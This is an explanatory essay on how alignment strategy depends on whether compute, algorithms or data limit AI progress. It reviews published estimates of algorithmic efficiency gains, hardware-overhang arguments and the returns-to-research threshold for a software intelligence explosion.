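# How AI alignment strategy depends on whether hardware, algorithms or data limit AI progress

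## The three inputs to AI progress and what it means for one to be the limit

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Anyone planning this work has to guess how soon dangerous systems will exist and how much time people will have to react. AI systems improve because developers use more computing power, better algorithms and better data, and at any given time a shortage of one of these may hold progress back. Which one is scarce affects both guesses, and therefore which preparations make sense.

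The division into three is conventional. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a primer from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, sums up the field in a sentence: machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data".

### Compute, algorithms and data

Compute is computing power, which comes from chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them running. Developers use it to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a huge set of examples. They measure compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

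Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, such as the network's architecture and training procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute than before to reach a given level of capability.

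Data is whatever the model learns from, including web text, images, recorded demonstrations, practice tasks and text written by other models. Its quality matters as well as its amount. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained models of the same size, on the same budget, with three collections of web text, and that their average scores across ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The seven-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the gain from the new network component that the paper presents. Data can also lack coverage. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the example of a model whose training data includes nothing about operating factory machines. More web pages of the usual kind would not help it operate them.

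### Effective compute

Researchers often combine compute and efficiency into a single quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains the reasoning behind effective compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If a better training recipe reaches some level of capability with a third of the FLOP, a developer who adopts it and keeps the same compute budget can get as far as someone with the old recipe and three times the budget. Hernandez and Brown used the measure early on, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, though they doubted that the 25-fold gain was typical of AI as a whole. The result always depends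 on which capability is measured, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) raises this difficulty for regulators who might want to write effective compute into law.

For example, if training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year, or 1,728× over three years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses similar figures. It multiplies cheaper hardware (1.5× a year), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×), and rounds the result down to 10× a year. The next section discusses how well the efficiency figure is known.

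If compute stopped growing, at most 3× a year would remain, unless the research behind that gain sped up. At that rate, three years would bring 27× instead of 1,728×, and the progress that used to take one year would take about two years and three months.

The 3× is an upper bound because it was measured while compute was growing, and some improvements are worth more in bigger training runs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one. A developer who stops scaling would no longer get these scale-dependent gains.

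Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare the usual view, C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, with a deliberately extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while training runs are large enough to exploit them. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but if A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000. The true relation is presumably less extreme. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might also look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

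### When an input is the limit

An input limits AI progress when a small percentage increase in it would speed up progress more than the same percentage increase in any other input. Progress is hardware-limited when more chips would help most, algorithm-limited when more ideas would, and data-limited when more or better data would.

Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the rest stay fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how rival developers might agree to hold back, assumes an elasticity of one half between research compute and the pace of progress, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra chips barely increased the pace.

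The input that has contributed most to past progress need not be the limit now. In the worked example, compute supplies 56% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), but this only shows that compute was plentiful. Spending is a somewhat better guide to the current limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company minimizes the cost of its research inputs, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. So if experiments take most of the budget, chips for experiments probably matter most at the margin. Spending doesn't show the importance of inputs that no one sells, such as an insight that nobody has had yet.

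How much a shortage of one input slows AI progress depends on how easily another input can replace it. If researchers can design around a lack of chips, the shortage is tolerable. If every test of an idea needs a fixed number of chips, however well it is designed, extra researchers just have to wait for chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and its value in AI research is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated it from a decade of data on four leading companies. Compute and labour were strong substitutes in one version of their model, but close to useless without each other in another version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

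### Two places where an input can bind

So far "progress" has covered two activities. Developers train models to make them more capable, and researchers experiment to find new algorithms. A shortage of an input can limit either activity.

Chips serve both. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model people will use. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas beforehand, and researchers need a lot of it because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. When people talk about compute and AI progress they usually mean training compute, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, yet most of the research money goes elsewhere. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final training runs at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the smaller Chinese companies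 Z.ai and MiniMax. The remainder paid for experiments, for generating data and for models that never came out. (These are shares of spending. In FLOP the final runs would probably loom larger, since they keep the chips busier.)

This is another reason to treat the 3× in the worked example as a ceiling. If the stock of chips stopped growing, experiments would eventually stop growing too, and new algorithms would probably arrive more slowly. Customers and safety researchers also compete for the same chips.

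Cunningham and colleagues draw the whole arrangement as a diagram of arrows. In words, it runs like this:

- human researchers + existing AI models + experiment compute + inference compute → better algorithms
- better algorithms + training compute + data → more capable AI models
- more capable AI models → back into the search for better algorithms

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, in this case one doing research. Past algorithmic discoveries can also make new ones easier or harder to find.

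The last arrow closes a loop in which AI helps to improve AI. The subject attracts so much attention because this loop could make progress accelerate. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 1%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the strength is 0.5. If experiments run short of chips, so that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by only 0.1%, the strength falls to 0.1, even though the first elasticity is still 1.

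Human labour limits the loop if AI systems can write the code for an experiment but lack the judgement to pick a good one. Data and training compute can limit it at a later step, when better algorithms are used to train better models. In a longer loop, capable models earn money that buys more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly. Two of these researchers also review the possible bottlenecks in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

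The diagram also clarifies the term "algorithm-limited". Algorithms come from research, and research uses chips. If discovery is slow because researchers lack the chips to run experiments, hardware is the limit. Progress is algorithm-limited only when discovery is slow because there are too few ideas, or too few people and AI systems able to come up with them.

### Why the regimes blur in practice

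The three regimes are distinct in principle, but the usual measurements do not separate algorithms from data. Most studies estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left over after accounting for the growth of training compute, which includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. This point is central to Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), and experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) support his argument, at least for small models. In those experiments, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 saved about three times as much compute as improvements in the models did. Nor can test scores and FLOP counts be used to determine how much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 came from its training data.

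A more accurate name for the remainder is software progress, meaning every gain in capability that does not come from more compute. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), already used the term this broadly, including data quality. But fast software progress could come from an abundance of new ideas or from using up the best data, and these lead to different futures.

Compute and data overlap as well. Genewein and colleagues describe several ways to use compute to produce data, such as letting a model think longer and training its successor on the results, or having AI agents practise in simulated environments. Where these methods work, a developer can make up for a shortage of data with more compute. Some algorithmic gains are similarly hard to classify because they appear only in large training runs. The statistics count them as algorithmic progress, but a developer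 without the chips gets nothing from them, so Forethought treats this dependence as a compute bottleneck.

The limit can also change. According to Forethought, high-quality web text ran short in 2025 and more of it would have made progress faster, but the overall pace held up because developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Chips could become a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger build-outs take longer, which will slow the growth of companies' chip stocks. A company could keep scaling up training for a year or two by moving chips over from experiments, so the shortage would hurt research before it affected the size of new models. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that compute growth would slow around 2029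 and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. Because of delays like these, today's models may not show what currently limits progress.

### Four questions that turn on the limit

For alignment strategy, four questions make the difference between these regimes worth caring about.

The limiting input can affect the speed of takeoff, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. This could take decades or months. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if ideas are the scarce input, a breakthrough may arrive when chips are already abundant and lead to very rapid change. A shortage of chips or data could instead slow each further step.

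The limiting input also affects the value of compute governance, the use of control over chips, data centres and training runs to steer AI development. This control is strong when progress needs more and more chips, and it weakens when better algorithms let a small cluster do what previously required a giant one.

The limiting input also affects the timing of safety research. If hardware is the limit, researchers would have some notice of when their results must be ready, because chip factories and data centres take years to build and their construction is visible. An algorithmic limit could end without notice, which favours starting early.

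Finally, warning shots are harmful or alarming AI incidents that people survive and that are visible enough to change what people do. There is more time for one to happen if AI improves gradually, through flawed and moderately capable systems, than if it improves suddenly. Which of these happens partly depends on which input limits progress.

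## What estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains measure

The usual estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains, about 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models. Later estimates range from about 1.6× to 60×. They differ partly because the evidence is limited and partly because researchers count different things as algorithmic efficiency. Some of the gains they count depend on a growing supply of chips or data, so the estimates are a poorer measure of what new ideas contribute than they seem.

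No one can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from each model's release date, approximate training compute and scores.

### Following a fixed capability over time

The simplest method is to choose a test score and track over time the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum was 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2023 and 10^23 FLOP at the start of 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

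The method is weak because each line is often based on only a handful of models. In an extreme case given by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and had used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency more than 200 million times in a year.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method uses all the models at once. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) from its size and the amount of training data:

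L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to this equation. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, at a steady rate:

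N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

They then replaced N and D in the scaling law with these effective quantities and fitted a and b to the historical record. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add together. If each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

The study's central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on three standard collections of text. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason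 at length or use tools.

This approach makes better use of scarce data, but it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) shows how that assumption can bias the estimate. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of more data, so if the fit understates that benefit, the estimated rate is too high. The fitted exponent for data was only about 0.04, far lower than in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. On a first pass, this would overstate the rate by a factor of about nine, and the corrected rate would be only about 12% a year. The bias could also go the other way, since companies with the largest datasets tend to have the best algorithms too.

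### Later estimates

Newer studies replace text prediction with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is only informative for a year or two, because early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones solve nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relation:

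capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. To find k, the researchers compared different-sized models within each generation of Meta's Llama, since these share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the central estimate is 6× a year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to find k. Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

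Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated how fast the compute needed to reach fixed capability levels fell across models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16× a year, and an average weighted towards the levels he judged to have the best data was about 60×. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

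Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two models drove the result. The developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for inefficient training with huge amounts of compute, so almost any later model looks much more efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, and Shah accepted that his specific claim had been wrong. He still thought the method was unreliable, with some reason, because one capability level gave a rate of about 30,000× a year.

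Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year between 2024 and 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone may run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an estimated algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3× a year. Price declines varied a lot with difficulty. On a set of advanced science questions, prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

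| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute for a fixed loss, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×; 1.5× to 64× on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a fixed score on combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, for MIRI (2025) | Least training compute of any model at a fixed benchmark score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |
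| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), as listed by Epoch AI | Training compute, from a statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model at a fixed score, after adjustments | 3× | 1.7× to 31× between score bands, before adjustments |
| Ho (2026) | His judgement of all the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho's best guess is now more than three times the figure he helped establish in 2024, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next.

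The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. By one estimate Ho cites, that training had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Benchmark scores also improve when developers train with those benchmarks in mind, whether or not the model becomes more useful elsewhere.

Scher's figure is also a catch-up rate. It measures how fast others can match a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Followers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though someone had to train the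 large model first. A catch-up rate is the right one for judging how long a compute threshold can keep others from gaining a capability, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if their developers got no more chips.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important innovations.

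Their starting point was a puzzle. The rate from the 2024 study compounds to a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to know which inventions it came from. They trained a small Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements turned out to be modest:

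- a newer activation function, the rule by which each artificial neuron responds to its input, saved a factor of 1.17
- a better way of encoding the position of words saved 1.44
- moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals in a steady range saved 1.87
- the modern optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, saved 1.67 compared with an older one
- different schedules for the speed of learning made less than 5% difference

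The improvements also overlapped, so undoing them one at a time overstates what each contributed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the original switch to the Transformer, gives 21.7×, but the complete modern model was only 7.9× more efficient than the older kind of network. The researchers compare undoing one improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

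The total rose to about 76× after adding other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token). A gap of nearly 300× remained unexplained.

They looked for it by training at several scales. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that read text one token at a time. The largest models had under 30 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve showing how the loss falls as compute rises, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove:

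- Transformer: loss proportional to compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss proportional to compute^(−0.067)

The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because their exponents differ. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs a multiple of C that grows roughly as C^0.39, since 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9× at a fairly high loss to 29× at a lower one. A 2017-style Transformer and a modern one had almost the same exponents (0.089 and 0.093), so the small improvements since 2017 seem to help about equally at any scale.

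The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published advice, known as Kaplan scaling after its first author, on how to divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Under this advice, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow about equally. The old advice did little harm in small runs but much more in large ones, so the gain from correcting it grew with compute budgets.

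Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the efficiency gains are 352× from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000×. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, supply 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

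Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation of some five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a 2017 design. Ho used earlier results from the same project, and extending those curves to 10^23 FLOP gave more than 20,000×. In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. LSTMs might also scale better than this if people spent years tuning large ones, as they have with Transformers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but weak evidence of how large those gains are today.

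Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1× a year. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm doesn't change. Measured against ordinary Transformers, it stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero.

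Steven Byrnes thinks this undermines the 2024 estimate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) he calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method, because the method counts further benefits from a switch made long before as new progress each year. One reader replied that the dataset contains models of many sizes from each period, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. That is right in principle, but compute rose over time in the data, which makes the effects of compute and date hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the exponents could vary, and these fitted nearly as well as the one they chose. The historical record probably can't settle whether Byrnes is right.

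Evidence from small models suggests that the efficiency gains available without scaling up are much less than 3× a year. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same eight chips and the same data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates from the contest's records that efficiency at this size has improved by about 1.6× a year since 2019. Even this may be too high, since some of the winning techniques only work on small models.

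### Gains that come from data

Better data is the other main explanation for the speed of measured progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, and add synthetic data, generated by other models, for the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

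The best direct test is Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models using combinations of seven recipes, starting with GPT-2, and seven public text collections from the same years. With 10^19 FLOP per run, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The product of these two figures is about 44, but going from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data cut the compute needed by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, which seems fair for test scores, but the compute savings evidently overlap. Their models were also tiny by current standards, so the results may overstate the gains from better data. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text. A large model can learn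 from mediocre text as well, and it would have to train on a small, carefully selected collection many times over.

Gundlach doubts that data quality explains so much even at small scale. Modern copies of GPT-2 match its scores with a third to a tenth of the training tokens, but OpenAI trained the original on about ten passes over the same limited text. Much of the saving may therefore come from using enough fresh text rather than better text. He estimates the gain from quality alone at roughly 2× to 4× over the period.

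The better explanation also depends on how a study measures capability. Better training data greatly improves scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, because developers can choose text that resembles those tests. Byrnes points out that it helps a model much less in predicting a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, which is close to what the 2024 study measured. So Millidge's argument applies more to the benchmark-based estimates of 6× or more, and scale-dependence applies more to the original 3× estimate.

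Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms now contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, when he thinks developers mostly scaled up models and data. He mentions new optimizers and DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it needed both new algorithms and models that earlier training had made good enough to succeed at some of the practice tasks.

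### What else the figures include

Byrnes sorts the changes in language models since 2018 into five groups:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.
2. Methods that let models handle long texts. He considers them important but can't put a number on them.
3. Engineering that makes a given training run use its chips better.
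4. Better data, including distillation.
5. Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as long reasoning, learning from human feedback and the use of tools.

Engineering work is easy to count twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year, which would come to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes finds that unbelievable and suggests how the estimate might have arisen. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys many more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%, which feels to them like a 1.5× gain. But the company is only using its larger stock of chips as well as it used the smaller one, so multiplying its growth in chips by this "algorithmic" gain counts the same improvement twice. One reader collected figures that fit this account.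 Large training runs from 2019 to 2024 reached between 30% and 55% of theoretical speed, with no strong trend. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and may have misread Amodei.

Byrnes also thinks it is a coincidence that training and running costs fall at similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools the two kinds of estimate because the rates are so close. He attributes the falling cost of running models mainly to distillation, since each year's small models learn from larger and better teachers. If he is right, part of that 3× a year depends on someone continuing to train larger models.

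Byrnes's breakdown of one case shows that a single figure can combine several causes. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses, but their product matches the total saving, and better learning algorithms account for about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale.

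Some observations are hard to explain by either scale or data. DeepSeek-V3 came about six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that. Better data could explain part of the gain, yet some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. Scale could explain another part, but Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for that improvement than scale, though he isn't sure either effect is large enough. Post-training may account for much of the rest, but developers publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to estimate a trend.

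### What a fast rate shows about the scarce input

A study that compares compute with scores can measure a gain of 3× a year without showing what caused it. Researchers may have found new ideas every year that work at any scale. They may have found one idea long ago that helped more each year as their training runs grew. Or they may have kept the same algorithms and selected their data better.

The source of efficiency gains matters when an input stops growing. If a chip shortage stopped training runs from growing, gains that depend on scale would stop too, but ideas that work at any scale would still help. Data selection could keep improving for a while, but most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment come from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can only help so much.

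A fast rate of discovery may partly reflect how many large experiments developers could run. An innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers with few chips could miss it. A steady flow of new ideas would therefore not show that progress is independent of hardware.

The two small-scale studies that hold compute or model size fixed both find pre-training gains of about 1.6× a year, although one includes better data and the other doesn't. This is well below the headline rate of 3×, which suggests that a good part of that rate came from growing training runs. But both studies used models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and neither covers post-training, the source of many recent gains.

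## How fast AI progress accelerates when algorithms are the limit

When algorithms are the limit, AI may improve slowly for years and then very quickly. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made the classic argument for this in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. ("Singularity" was then a common word for the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.) They began with several AI researchers' prediction that chips matching the brain's processing power would be cheap within a few decades, and that someone would write the software within two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics disputed the prediction about software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it intelligent. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would happen if the critics were right about the software but chips kept improving.

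### Late discoveries and spare chips

Sandberg (2010) summarized the pair's argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. More chips make an AI system more powerful by letting it run faster, as a larger model or as more copies. If chips are the scarce input, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford it, and it will take up nearly all their computing power. Takeoff then starts only as fast as the supply of chips grows. If insight is the scarce input, chips will keep improving past the necessary level while researchers look for the right algorithm. When someone finds it, there will be far more chips than it needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, allows many copies, or faster and larger ones, to run at once.

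If the first human-level system needs 1% of its developers' chips, they can run 100 copies on the first day. Had they known the algorithm all along, they would have built the system about 13 years earlier, when their chips could run only one copy, and the number of copies would have doubled every two years as chips improved. Both cases reach 100 copies on the same date, but in the second, people have had 13 years to get used to them. Sandberg concluded that anyone who expects the software to be hard to develop should expect a late, sharp takeoff, and that it is difficult to argue for a late but gradual one.

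An overhang on its own produces only one jump. A hundred copies do the work of a hundred people, and after the first day their number grows only as fast as the chip supply. Any further acceleration has to come from the copies' work, such as improving the algorithms.

The claim that an early takeoff would start slowly has held up less well. Training a modern AI system takes far more compute than running it, so when training ends, its developers have enough compute to run many copies. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model only ten times as large. Each copy needs ten times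 as much compute to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a newer estimate for a single company in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and on a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. They assume that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's models, but it could need far more at first. Eth and Davidson point out that if a system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

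If human-level AI arrives early, progress could still accelerate abruptly afterwards. Even if a shortage of chips determines when developers can train the first human-level system, they may be able to run millions of copies of it soon after.

### Whether the missing software would arrive all at once

The sharp takeoff that Shulman and Sandberg described requires a large hardware overhang, which builds up only if the software arrives late and is nearly useless until the last piece is in place. If useful algorithms arrive one by one, even slowly, developers can use each on the chips available at the time, so AI improves gradually and no large overhang builds up.

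Sandberg's evidence is mainly about why progress might come late. He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He attributed this to steps that have to happen in sequence. Important ideas are rare, each experiment has to finish before the next can build on it, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't replace 1,000 people working for ten.

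AI algorithms appear to have improved fairly steadily since 2012. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long efficiency took to double in different kinds of AI: 9 to 16 months in image recognition, 4 to 6 months in translation, about 4 months in the board game Go and about 8 months in language models. Algorithms outside AI have improved less evenly. In one survey, close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average.

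Averages like these can hide large single discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the Transformer was worth a factor of 352 by 2023. Researchers found the Transformer in 2017, when training runs were small, so the gain built up gradually as runs grew. If they had found it in 2023, they would have got the whole gain at once. This would have been a small-scale example of the mechanism Shulman and Sandberg describe.

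Efficiency trends are therefore evidence against the idea that a single missing discovery has held AI back. But they can't rule out an undiscovered method that works very differently from today's, because they only cover methods already found.

### When AI does the research

Shulman and Sandberg treated insight as something people had to wait for. In the modern version of the argument, AI might do the research. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that can do every job in AI research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms speed up research enough that each improvement comes faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

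Diminishing returns work against this, since researchers find the easiest improvements first. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency here means how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do, so doubling it is as good as running twice as many AI researchers.

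The threshold at r = 1 follows in four steps, if research effort is proportional to software efficiency:

1. By the definition of r, efficiency S grows with cumulative effort Q as S = Q^r, in suitable units.
2. To double S, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling of S, the AI workforce does twice as much work per day.
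4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce is also twice as productive, so progress continues at the same exponential rate. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, so a workforce twice as productive finishes it in about 11% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and about 35% more time.

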